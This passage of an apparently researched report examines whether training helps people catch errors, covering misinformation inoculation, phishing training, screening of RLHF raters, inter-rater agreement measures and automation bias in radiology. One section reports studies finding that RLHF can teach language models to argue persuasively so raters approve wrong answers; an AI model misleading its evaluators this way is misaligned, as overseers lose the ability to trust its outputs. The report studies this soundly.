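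The choice of test items probably explains part of the disagreement. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, tested videos about emotional language with a manipulative and a neutral version of each news story. Someone who has learned to notice emotional language should do well on this test even if they can't tell whether a story is true. The same lesson helps less with real headlines, because accurate news can also be emotional. Seabrooke and colleagues similarly point out that polarisation, which Bad News treats as a warning sign, also appears in reputable newspapers.

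This can't be the whole explanation, because Simchon and colleagues found a benefit from games too. The amount of data may also matter. Seabrooke and colleagues list the change in discrimination in 14 experiments with Bad News. Nearly all the changes are positive, but most are below 0.2 standard deviations. A single experiment could easily miss a gain that small, while an analysis of many might detect it. However, eight of the 14 experiments had no control group, so practice or easier headlines could account for some of the improvement.

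The results on suspicion are harder to reconcile. Players became stricter in most of the experiments on that list, and belief in true tweets fell in all four Canadian replications, but Simchon and colleagues found no general increase in suspicion. Inoculation probably helps people recognise the techniques it teaches. Bad News may also improve their judgement of news in general, but any gain is small and often comes with greater distrust of true news.

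Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that the game's benefit is limited because it focuses on false news and teaches players little about true news. Similarly, the novices who studied only X-rays of dangerous objects flagged many harmless bags.

### What remains after a month

Maertens and colleagues measured how quickly the effects fade. They ran five experiments with 11,759 Americans in total, testing people immediately, after about ten days or after about 30 days. The table shows the difference between inoculated people and a control group, in standard deviations.

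| Time of test | Text | Game | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| After 8–9 days | 0.38 | 0.24 (could be chance) | No figure |
| After 29 days | 0.28 | No reliable effect | 0.23 |
| After 29 days, with a reminder | 0.48 | No reliable effect | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The columns are hard to compare because each experiment measured something different. In the text experiment, people estimated what share of climate scientists believe humans are causing global warming. A misleading petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. When people read the inoculation first, their estimates rose from 85% to 92% despite the petition. But the inoculation also told them about the scientific consensus, so the test partly measured whether they remembered a fact.

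The game experiment measured only how unreliable people found misleading posts, so its effect could reflect better recognition, greater suspicion of posts in general, or both. The video experiments compared ratings of manipulative and neutral posts, so they are the best evidence of whether a skill lasts. However, average ratings also depend on how people use the scale.

About three-quarters of the video's effect remained after 29 days, but the effect was small to begin with. However, Maertens and colleagues write in their discussion that the effects of videos lost statistical significance within two weeks unless people had a reminder. The experiment with the 29-day result also tested people straight after the video, and Maertens and colleagues believe such a test can itself act as a reminder. The effect of a video with no test afterwards might fade faster.

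The effect of the text fell by almost half in eight days and then more slowly, much as people forget other things they have learned. The effect of the game fell by more than two-thirds in nine days. The difference may not be due to format, because the game taught six techniques while the text dealt with one claim. Maertens and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the effect of text faded faster than that of a game when both taught techniques. Their own game experiment also had only about 135 people per group. The game's effect after nine days was about the same size as the video's after 29, but only the video experiment was large enough to show that the effect was unlikely to be chance.

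Almost half of the participants in the text and game experiments dropped out before the 29-day test. Drop-out rates were similar across the groups, so drop-out probably didn't cause the differences between them. But the participants who stayed may have been more conscientious than most people who take a course at work.

The network meta-analysis also seems to fit this pattern of decay. Relative to the control groups, inoculated people did worse after four weeks than immediately after training, by about 0.22 in d′. The meta-analysis reports that discrimination improved after three to four weeks, but its supplementary tables suggest that the control groups improved too, by about 0.18 in d′ after four weeks. The less attentive participants may have dropped out, or the later headlines may have been easier. The reported improvement therefore doesn't show that inoculation takes time to work.

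### What should a reminder contain?

In the last video experiment, some people watched another video nine days after the first. One group saw the original again. A second saw a video that repeated how to spot emotional language but left out the warning about the threat of misinformation. A third saw only the warning.

After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 for people who had reviewed how to spot the technique, compared with 0.23 for those with no reminder. Repeating the original (0.25) or the warning (0.26) made hardly any difference.

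Maertens and colleagues conclude that reminders work mainly by strengthening memory. They gave people a quiz about the lesson and asked how motivated they were to resist misinformation. Reviewing the technique improved quiz scores, but none of the three reminders reliably increased motivation. People who remembered more of the lesson were also better at judging the posts.

Better memory did not always improve judgement, though. Watching the original video again improved quiz scores slightly more than reviewing the technique did (0.33 standard deviations, against 0.27), but barely improved people's ability to judge the posts. Similarly, people who played a five-minute version of Bad News as a reminder remembered the lesson better but did not consistently rate misleading posts as less reliable. Attentiveness may also partly explain the link between memory and judgement, since attentive people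 are likely to do well on tests of both.

For the charity, these results favour a reminder such as "Look up every percentage in the source" over "Remember that AI makes mistakes". If people forget most in the first week or two, as they did with the text, the reminder should come soon after the course. Teaching one thing at a time may also help. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, Van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) cite earlier research in which the effects of lessons on a single technique lasted longer than those of lessons on several, but protected against less.

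### An advert that seemed to work for five months

Van der Linden and colleagues also ran a field study that seems to show no decay. They showed Instagram users in Britain, aged 18 to 34, a 19-second advert about emotional manipulation that included the invented headline "Yoga linked to terrifying full body cancer". Between one and ten days later, 59.6% of the viewers who answered a one-question quiz recognised the manipulation in another headline, compared with 38.2% of a control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap was still about 22 points.

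This is weak evidence of a lasting skill. The quiz had only one headline, which was manipulative, so a person who distrusted everything would have got it right. The researchers couldn't fully randomise who saw the advert, and the people who answered after five months were probably not those who had answered earlier.

People who had seen the advert were also about four times as likely to answer the quiz as people in the control group. To get 403 answers from each group, the researchers had to target 45,285 viewers and 188,137 controls. Viewers got the quiz only if they had watched at least half of the advert. If they were more interested in misinformation to begin with, they would probably have done better on the quiz even without the advert, and that advantage could easily last five months.

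### Phishing training at a large employer

Employees don't choose their training the way Instagram users choose which adverts to watch. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested how well phishing training works during ordinary work, in a trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation. Over eight months, the organisation sent each employee a series of simulated phishing emails and recorded who clicked on the links.

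Every employee had to complete online security training once a year, much of it about phishing and similar tricks. Employees took it at different times, so the researchers could check whether those who had finished recently were harder to fool. People who had completed the training in the previous month clicked about as often as people who had last completed it more than a year before.

A flat line like this probably means that the annual training did little to stop people clicking in the first place. It could also mean that the training worked and its benefits never faded, but that is unlikely, because in earlier studies improvement on security quizzes had disappeared within one to five months. The researchers had no comparison group of employees who had never taken the training, so they couldn't test this directly.

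The researchers did run a controlled trial of a second kind of training, shown as soon as someone clicked on a simulated phishing link. The organisation randomly assigned employees to one of four versions of the lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page. The click rate among trained employees was 1.7 percentage points lower than in the control group. The email's content had a much larger effect. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on one about the vacation policy.

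More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of the sessions. In one laboratory study that Ho and colleagues cite, participants spent 15 minutes on training. This difference may help explain why phishing training has looked better in the laboratory than at work.

Employees who completed an interactive lesson, in which they answered questions about an example phishing email, were about 19% less likely to fall for a later one than those who did not finish such a lesson. Employees who completed a page of written advice showed no similar improvement over those who did not. Ho and colleagues take this as some evidence that the interactive lesson itself helped, and that the people who finished it weren't simply more careful. But an interactive lesson takes more effort to finish than a page of text, so those who finished it may still have been unusually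 careful people.

Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which training worked no better than emails warning people about the consequences of failing another phishing test, but in the video experiment a reminder of the threat added little. One possible reason is that office workers often know how to recognise phishing but aren't thinking about it when they open their email, so a warning might be enough to make them look more carefully. It might also make them suspicious of every email. The training in the UC San Diego Health trial could have had the same effect, but the trial counted only clicks on simulated phishing, not mistrust of genuine messages.

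### Would training on AI errors last?

The comparison with misinformation works best for errors that follow a pattern. For instance, chatbots sometimes invent references, and a reviewer can learn to search for each one. Someone who learned this in a course would probably forget it quickly at first and then more slowly, as the people who read the climate text did. A reminder of how to do the search should help more than another warning about invented references.

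The comparison does not hold for errors that have no recognisable form. A manipulative headline contains frightening language because its author wants to frighten people, and readers can see that language. When a chatbot writes 14% instead of 4.1%, the mistake may involve no persuasive technique, and the sentence around the figure may be ordinary. The charity manager could remember every detail of a course on misinformation and still miss the error.

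The manager has to remember to open the housing report to catch that error. A checklist that requires the figure from the report would be a more reliable reminder than a lesson from months ago. It would also be harder to ignore than the phishing lessons that many employees closed within seconds.

An organisation could test how long the gains from a course last by asking staff to check a few summaries with planted errors a week after the course, and different ones one month and six months later. It could then compare their results with those of staff who haven't yet taken the course. The test would also need summaries without errors, because staff might forget how to find errors but remain suspicious and flag sound work.

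Some lessons about a particular AI system will go out of date before people forget them, so trainers should check that a lesson is still true before reminding people of it. Outdated lessons are less of a concern in the regular training of airport screeners.

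## Can people who rate language-model outputs be trained and screened?

AI companies and researchers pay raters to judge language-model answers, mark errors in them or choose the best of several. Many raters are crowdworkers, who do short paid tasks through an online platform and may know little about the subject. Because raters check answers week after week, they have less time to forget what they learn than staff who take one course a year.

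Raters' judgements matter because developers use them to train models. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, an early model built to follow instructions. Raters ranked between four and nine answers to the same request. OpenAI trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict their rankings, then trained the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

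Suppose a fluent summary of the housing report gives the rise in rents as 14%, while a clumsier one gives the correct figure of 4.1%. A rater who doesn't open the report will probably prefer the fluent summary. If many raters do the same, training will reward fluency and not discourage wrong figures. Developers also use ratings to evaluate models, so errors that raters miss can make a model look more accurate than it is.

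Raters who notice an error may have instructions to prioritize something else. OpenAI's researchers told the raters who labelled InstructGPT's training data to treat helpfulness as more important than truthfulness, and reversed that order only for the final evaluations.

### How projects choose and check raters

A rating project usually starts with written guidelines and a qualification test, in which applicants judge items that experts have already judged. Those who pass may practise with feedback. Once rating begins, the organisers hide items with known answers among the ordinary ones and give some items to several raters to see how often they agree. They retrain or remove raters who do badly.

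*Help Me Write a Story* (2025) describes most of these steps for people who judged AI feedback on stories. Raters completed a tutorial, then took a quiz on three stories that experts had annotated. After each batch, the researchers checked how often raters agreed and how long they spent on each story, and marked the work of unusual raters by hand. They threw out the work of raters who failed these checks and had other people redo about 360 responses.

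A qualification test may not select for skills it doesn't measure. OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, mainly looking for people who could recognise sensitive or harmful text. Applicants had to flag the same sensitive passages as the researchers, rank answers in a similar order and write good replies to delicate requests. The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement with the researchers and 6 out of 7 for the writing. No part of the test specifically measured the ability to find factual errors, so those who passed may have been no better at finding them than those who failed.

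Better instructions can improve ratings without practice. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) gave 307 people clear rules, incomplete rules or general standards for a labelling task, and offered about half of them an incentive payment. Clear rules and the incentive payment improved performance, but the improvement may not carry over to a different task with different rules.

Hidden items can also be used to train raters, if raters see the right answer after a mistake. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) describes systems that do this and warn inaccurate raters before blocking them. It also cites evidence that the choice of training examples can bias raters, a risk also seen in the experiments with planted Ts and Os.

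### Why better scores after screening don't prove learning

Selection means keeping people who already judge well, while training means making the same people better. Both raise the average quality of a group. Suppose half the applicants for rating work catch 30% of errors and the other half catch 70%, for an average of 50%. Keeping only the better half raises the average to 70% without anyone improving.

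*LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) used a tutorial followed by heavy selection. In its qualification task, 230 people marked errors in generated text. The researchers invited 50 of them to do the main task, and 45 accepted. To be invited, people had to score above 0.5 on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. The tutorial may well have helped, but selection alone would have made the invited group better than the original 230.

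Luck can make retraining look effective too. A rater who has a 50% chance of catching any given error will catch one or none on a four-error test 31% of the time. If the company then retrains the rater and gives a new four-error test, the rater will catch two on average, so the retraining will seem to have worked even if it was useless.

It is just as hard to tell whether raters improve with experience on the job. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took a qualification test in marking the names of diseases in medical abstracts, and 145 passed and did some of the work. Their average F1 was 0.764, while those who completed at least 100 abstracts averaged 0.791. Practice may have improved their work, but the better raters may also have stayed longer.

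To separate the two effects, a company could randomly assign people who pass its test either to practise or to start work immediately, and then test everyone on new items. It would also have to test the people who quit during practice. Otherwise, the average could rise just because the weakest trainees had left.

### What agreement between raters measures

Two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they flag items at random. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by comparing their actual agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

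κ = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers. Each flags 20, and they give the same verdict on 80. If they flagged at random, both would flag an answer 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both would pass it 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Chance agreement is therefore 68%, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or 0.375. A kappa of 0 means they agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree.

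Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, not whether either is right. Suppose that 30 of 100 answers are faulty and that each rater correctly flags 20 of them, ten of which both flag. The raters agree on 80 answers and together catch all 30 faulty ones. If instead both flag the same ten faulty answers and pass everything else, kappa rises to 1, but they miss 20 of the 30.

Two raters can easily both miss an error like this. If neither opens the housing report, both will probably accept the 14%. A third rater who opens it will disagree with them and may look unreliable in a check of how often raters agree.

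### Raters who agree and are wrong

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) found this problem in ratings of chatbot answers to medical questions. The raters were medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers. They judged each answer section by section, and any two of them gave the same verdict on a section 85% of the time.

Nearly all of this agreement came from sections that both raters passed. Raters flagged about 10% of sections on average, so chance alone would have produced about 82% agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works for any number of raters, was only 0.15.

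Cecil and Freedman had GPT-5 check the same sections for errors the raters had missed. They then asked medical experts and professional fact-checkers to rule on the doubtful cases. By these rulings, an individual rater had caught only about 20% of the errors.

The raters' unanimous verdicts would have made a poor answer key. Only 2% of GPT-5's flags were correct according to those verdicts, but 90% were correct once the experts and fact-checkers had ruled. A careful person who found the same errors would also have seemed to be raising false alarms.

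The 20% hit rate is approximate. The experts and fact-checkers read comments from GPT-5 and the raters, which may have swayed them. They also counted some problems, such as missing information, that the raters' instructions had largely left out. Both would make the raters look worse than they were. But nobody rechecked most of the sections that both GPT-5 and the raters had passed, so some errors were probably missed.

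*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports a similar problem in an existing collection of AI-written summaries. Of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled as consistent with their sources, 128 contained factual inconsistencies. A language model flagged possible errors, and people decided which were real. Two people agreed on 88% of a sample of 150 examples, with a kappa of 0.73. If hidden test items used labels like the original ones, raters who found a genuine error would lose marks for it.

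Agreement between raters is better evidence of accuracy when they check answers against a reliable reference. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators compared models' answers with verified answers and supporting evidence, and kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of the 17 models. But a project can do this only for questions that somebody has already answered correctly, which excludes many of the new questions users ask.

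### Confident answers hide errors

Raters can be attentive and still miss factual errors. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to judge answers from several language models. To check attention, they included some answers to a different question. Raters scored these lower than the answers beside them more than 97% of the time, so most were paying attention.

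But the raters also marked the off-topic answers as less factual, even though they were instructed to judge whether statements were true regardless of the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's general impression of an answer influences how they judge particular faults.

In a second experiment, the researchers secretly instructed the models to sound either assertive or uncertain. They checked a sample of the answers themselves and found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had reported. The difference was largest for assertive answers. Crowdworkers thought the uncertain answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but by the researchers' count they contained fewer. The researchers' judgements are an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing.

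Asking for a single overall score makes the problem worse. Factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals to answer did, and more assertive answers tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). Cecil and Freedman also found that when an answer had only one or two sections and every section was faulty, the most common overall rating was still "fully accurate." A company that wants raters to catch errors should therefore ask them to check individual claims.

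### Does training on ratings make errors harder to spot?

If raters reward confidence, a model could learn to sound right even when it is wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that models have an incentive to exploit quirks in how people label answers, and that using the same raters to evaluate the finished model would not reveal the problem.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with 35 people who judged answers about long stories and ten students who judged computer programs. Beforehand, all of them practised on warm-up examples, and the researchers checked their error rates. Participants earned more for correct judgements. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers before and after the models went through RLHF.

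| Task | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more accurate after RLHF. People judging the stories used the full three minutes for output from both before and after RLHF, and those judging programs spent slightly longer on the ones written after it, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

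In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the experiment pushed the models towards persuasion. The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could only reward arguments that sounded good. About a third of the programming problems were also cut short.

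Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full story and using a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, instead of staying flat. They didn't repeat the other two set-ups or the tests with people.

Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, although they accept that this training can create an incentive to mislead. The criticism doesn't undo the finding that raters who had practised, passed a check and stood to earn more for being right still approved most of the wrong answers about stories once a model had learned to argue persuasively. The raters had only three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), so more time might have helped.

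### Training people to recognise AI-written text

The closest thing to a trial of rater training measures whether people can tell if a person or a machine wrote a text. Like spotting synthetic images, this is a different task from finding errors.

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested three short kinds of training for crowdworkers deciding whether a text was written by a person or by GPT-3, a much older model than today's. Untrained workers were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Accuracy was 52% with detailed instructions, 53% with pairs of texts to compare, and 55% with practice examples and feedback.

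Only the practice examples made a statistically significant difference overall, and the difference was not significant within any single type of text. Based on the published averages, people who had practised recognised about 50% of the machine-written texts and mislabelled about 39% of the human-written ones, while both figures were about 36% for untrained people. Practice was therefore associated with a d′ of about 0.3, compared with about 0 for the untrained group. That group came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers had not randomly assigned people to training or no training.

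In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 254 Czech speakers to get feedback either after each question or only at the end. Each question showed two short texts, one written by a person and the other by GPT-4o, and asked which was which. People who got immediate feedback were right 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for the other group. Because every pair contained one text of each kind, people couldn't raise their scores just by calling more texts AI-generated.

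Feedback also corrected misplaced confidence. Without feedback, people did worse than chance when they were most certain. But the experiment measured accuracy only while people were still getting feedback.

Selecting raters can produce much higher scores. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, began with five people. Four had little or no experience of using AI for writing and did about as well as guessing. The fifth edited AI-written text every day and recognised it almost perfectly, so the researchers recruited four more people with similar backgrounds. This new group of five frequent users recognised 92.7% of AI-written articles in the first test and mislabelled 3–4% of human-written ones. Across 300 articles, their majority verdict was wrong once.

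Russell and colleagues gave these five people no training or feedback. Using AI may have taught them what its writing looks like, but the study can't show how much a beginner would gain from the same experience. One of them recognised 93% of paraphrased articles by GPT-4o but only 17% of articles by a newer model, o1-pro. A rater who passes a qualification test may therefore need to take another when the model changes.

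None of these studies randomly assigned raters to training and then counted the errors they caught in AI output.

### Hiring raters with professional knowledge

Some recent projects look for raters with relevant professional knowledge. Prolific, the platform where Hosking and colleagues found their crowdworkers, also certifies medical experts and fact-checkers. Cecil and Freedman recruited people there to make the final rulings.

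All three groups of initial raters missed most of the errors, even the medical professionals. The experts who made the rulings had an easier job, because they mainly saw sections that someone had already questioned. They found a major error in 35% of their first judgements, which they made before reading any comments, and in another 12% they said they needed to do more research.

Specialists also need to know what to look for. The specialists in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* rarely noticed false citation details unprompted, and one noticed only because the chatbot had got the specialist's own name wrong. When specialists later worked from a list of error types, particular kinds of invented information were among the errors they identified most often. Specialists can't tell from subject knowledge alone whether a page number is real, so a project that hires them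 still has to ask them to look it up.

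## How much of the gap to experts does training close?

A course can make non-experts better at finding errors and still leave them well behind experts. To see how far behind, a researcher can give the same items to experts, to untrained non-experts and to non-experts who have taken the course. The gap is the experts' score minus the untrained group's score, and the share of it that training closes is

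share closed = (trained non-experts − untrained non-experts) ÷ (experts − untrained non-experts)

Suppose untrained staff at the charity catch 50% of faulty statements, trained staff catch 60% and housing economists catch 90%, and all three groups wrongly flag 20% of sound statements. The course has then closed 10 points of the 40-point gap, or a quarter of it.

The false-alarm rates need to be equal because otherwise greater suspicion would look like progress. Course A only made staff more suspicious, but it raised their hit rate from 50% to 70%, so it would seem to have closed half of the gap to these economists. Calculating the share from d′ avoids this problem but can give a slightly different answer. In the example, d′ is 0.84 for untrained staff, 1.09 for trained staff and 2.12 for the economists, so training has closed 20% of the gap.

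Few studies allow this calculation, because most measure either the effect of training or the gap between experts and novices, but not both. Combining results from different studies doesn't solve the problem. In one baggage experiment, professional screeners had a d′ of 2.29 and students 1.15, and in another, novices who had studied both threats and safe items had a d′ of 1.45. The formula then gives 26%, but the two experiments used different bags and threats, so the result means very little.

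Few experiments have compared trained novices with experts on the same task. *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs* describes one in which undergraduates practised finding hip fractures on X-rays. After training, the average student was still less accurate than board-certified radiologists. The students also spent less time on each image, which may explain some of the remaining gap. More encouragingly, *Multiple expressions of “expert” abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* cites several studies in which people learned to locate abnormalities in medical images without years of medical training.

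### Experts miss errors too

If training closed the whole gap between a novice and the experienced teachers in *EduPanel*, the novice would still miss nearly half of even the largest errors. The teachers detected 29% of the AI scores that Dong and colleagues had falsified by two points, 41% of those falsified by three points and 55% of those falsified by four. They also rarely acted on their doubts, revising 21% of their own scores where the AI score was false and 17% where it was sound.

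Peer reviewers of medical research do no better. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment in which a journal added nine major errors to reports of clinical trials and sent the reports to its reviewers, who found an average of 2.6 errors. Training may not help reviewers much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* combined four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that workshops, self-teaching, feedback and mentoring had no detectable effect on the quality of reviews. The estimate was imprecise, and the quality of a review is not the same as the number of errors it catches.

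The share of the gap that training closes can make a course look better than it is. If novices catch 20% of errors and experts catch 30%, a course that closes the whole gap still leaves novices missing 70% of errors.

### Short training on synthetic images

A study of intelligence analysts who heard a 30-minute talk on AI-generated images provides a rough estimate. Before the talk, analysts with no experience of digital forensics judged 62.7% of images correctly, and those with more than a year of experience judged 73.9% correctly. Kamali and colleagues report that the inexperienced group improved by 9.2 percentage points after the talk, which is 82% of the original gap.

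That figure may overstate how much of the gap training closes. Each group had only about ten people, and the inexperienced analysts may have scored low on the first test by chance, in which case they would probably have improved without training. The experienced analysts were also poor stand-ins for experts, since members of the public had scored about 75% on the larger collection that supplied the images.

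A much larger experiment shows how the choice of experts can change the answer. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary people with super-recognisers, who score exceptionally well on tests of recognising real faces. The training took about five minutes. It pointed out flaws in six synthetic faces, such as a tooth in the middle of the mouth, and gave people ten practice questions with feedback. In one task, people judged whether a single face was real. In the other, they saw a real and a synthetic face side by side and had to pick the synthetic one.

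| Group | Synthetic faces recognised (single faces) | d′ (single faces) | Correct choices (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people, untrained | 31% | −0.49 | 42% |
| Ordinary people, trained | 51% | −0.07 | 48% |
| Super-recognisers, untrained | 41% | 0.02 | 54% |
| Super-recognisers, trained | 64% | 0.74 | 64% |

A negative d′ means that people judged real faces to be synthetic more often than they judged synthetic faces to be synthetic. Untrained ordinary people had a negative d′ because the synthetic faces looked more real to them than the photographs did.

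Training closed 82% of the gap in d′ for single faces between ordinary people and untrained super-recognisers. But those super-recognisers performed at about chance, so training only brought ordinary people from below chance to roughly chance. Measured against trained super-recognisers, it closed 34% of the gap. Both groups improved by similar amounts with training. The gap between them went from 0.51 to 0.80 in d′ for single faces and from 12 to 16 percentage points for pairs, but neither increase was statistically significant.

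Gray and colleagues suggest that super-recognisers probably use cues the lesson did not teach. If they already relied on flaws such as the extra tooth, they should have gained less from a lesson about them. If so, the training taught both groups something new and did not teach ordinary people what super-recognisers already knew.

Training also made people slower. Ordinary people took about 3.0 seconds on a single face with training and 1.6 without it, while super-recognisers took 4.3 and 2.2 seconds. Looking longer may account for some of the improvement, although response time was related to sensitivity in only one of the two trained groups. The trained and untrained groups were made up of different people. Nobody was tested again later, so the experiment can't show how long the gains lasted.

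### What years of experience add

Unlike super-recognisers, who have an unusual ability, radiologists have years of study and practice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

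| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's advice was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced group outscored the inexperienced group by about 26 points, but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time. The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. Planted errors also misled doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course, so neither long experience nor AI training seems to be enough protection.

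By the same formula, the moderately experienced radiologists were only about a fifth of the way from the inexperienced group to the very experienced one. If that much practice closes so little of the gap, a brief course is unlikely to close most of it for novices.

The table probably overstates the harm that wrong advice did. Nobody in the experiment rated the mammograms without advice, so the 80% doesn't measure how well the radiologists would have done alone. They might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms anyway. Sánchez (2026) warns in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that the studies showing harm from reliance on AI do not establish how large the effects are.

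A newer experiment found that training in the subject gave much better protection against AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 trainee radiologists read written descriptions of breast scans, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step for the patient 77.3% of the time when the estimate was correct, but only 45.3% of the time when it was wrong. Among trainees in their last two years, who had all completed a placement in breast radiology, the rate fell only from 90.7% to 89.3%.

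These trainees probably seemed harder to mislead than radiologists with 15 years of experience because their task was easier. The descriptions stated what was on the scan, so trainees only had to know what it meant. The false estimates also differed from the sound ones by at least 33 percentage points, so they should look absurd to someone who knows the subject. On a five-point scale, the advanced trainees' median confidence in the false estimates was 1, compared with 3 for the beginners. Subject knowledge may therefore protect people well against large errors when the findings are clearly described, but less well when they have to interpret an image themselves.

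### Which part of the gap can a short course close?

Non-experts may miss an error because they don't check, don't know how AI systems commonly fail, or lack knowledge of the subject. A short course could plausibly help with the first two problems, but it can't replace the subject knowledge that comes with a degree in medicine or housing law.

How much of the gap a course can close therefore depends on which errors people have to find. Suppose a set of AI-written reports contains 60 errors that anyone could find by looking at the sources and 40 that only someone who knows housing law could recognise. The charity manager finds 30 of the first 60 and none of the other 40. A housing lawyer finds 54 of the first 60 and 36 of the other 40, so the gap between them is 60 errors. An excellent course might teach the manager to find 54 of the first 60 too, but still none of the other 40, which would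 close 24 ÷ 60, or 40%, of the gap. If researchers had planted only the first 60 errors, the same course would seem to have closed the whole gap.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries. On some scans, an AI system had marked an aneurysm where there was none. Without the marks, inexperienced and very experienced readers both rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable. With the marks, inexperienced readers rated only 23.3% as unremarkable, while the figure for very experienced readers did not change.

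A short course may not fix this problem, even though the inexperienced readers had seemed to judge the scans just as well on their own. Some of the false marks pointed to harmless variations in an artery. Without AI, an inexperienced reader might have passed the scan because they never noticed the variation. Once the system pointed it out, they would have needed to know that it wasn't an aneurysm. Telling them to trust AI less might have made them reject the false marks, but it wouldn't have helped them tell false marks from true ones.

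Experts also fail to check AI's work. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median share of cancers that readers found dropped from 71% to 39% when AI missed them, and that radiologists spent less time looking at those cancers. A course that made people check more carefully might therefore help both experts and novices catch more errors, but the gap between them might stay the same, as it did with synthetic faces.

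A classroom exercise suggests that checking is not enough without some knowledge. For *Visualization of AI Accuracy* (2024), psychology students had an AI system write a literature review on their final paper's topic, then marked inaccurate text in red, accurate but arbitrary text in yellow, and accurate and useful text in green. Their checking included searching library catalogues for the sources the AI system had cited, according to Seaver College's *Psychology Professor Jessica Cail Proposes Practical Teaching Practices Amid Growing AI Use*.

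Students in lower-division courses, usually taken in the first two years of a US degree, expected more inaccuracies than students in upper-division courses. Yet they marked less of the text as inaccurate and said they would trust AI-generated content more in future. They already expected errors and the assignment made them check, so a warning or reminder would probably have helped little. Cail, who ran the exercise, suggests that the upper-division students did better because they had more experience evaluating research.

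That is plausible, but the exercise doesn't measure a gap in detection. Each student checked a different review, and the amount of red text doesn't show how many of the marks were right. The upper-division students may have chosen topics where AI made more mistakes, or they may have been more willing to reject what they read.

Experts can also compare AI output with their own answer. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), people took a test with help from an AI assistant. Experts mostly used it to confirm what they already thought, and they were more likely than novices to recognise and ignore its false statements. Novices used it to learn, often typing in the test question almost word for word. A short course could teach novices to write down an answer before asking, but that answer would be a poor check if they didn't know the subject.

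Even if a course could eliminate carelessness, non-experts would probably still miss many errors. Sánchez reports that knowledge gaps and cognitive biases contribute about equally to doctors' diagnostic errors, and that training aimed only at the biases has had inconsistent results. Novices have larger knowledge gaps than doctors, so those gaps probably account for a larger share of the errors novices miss.

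### Mistakes that take no expertise to recognise

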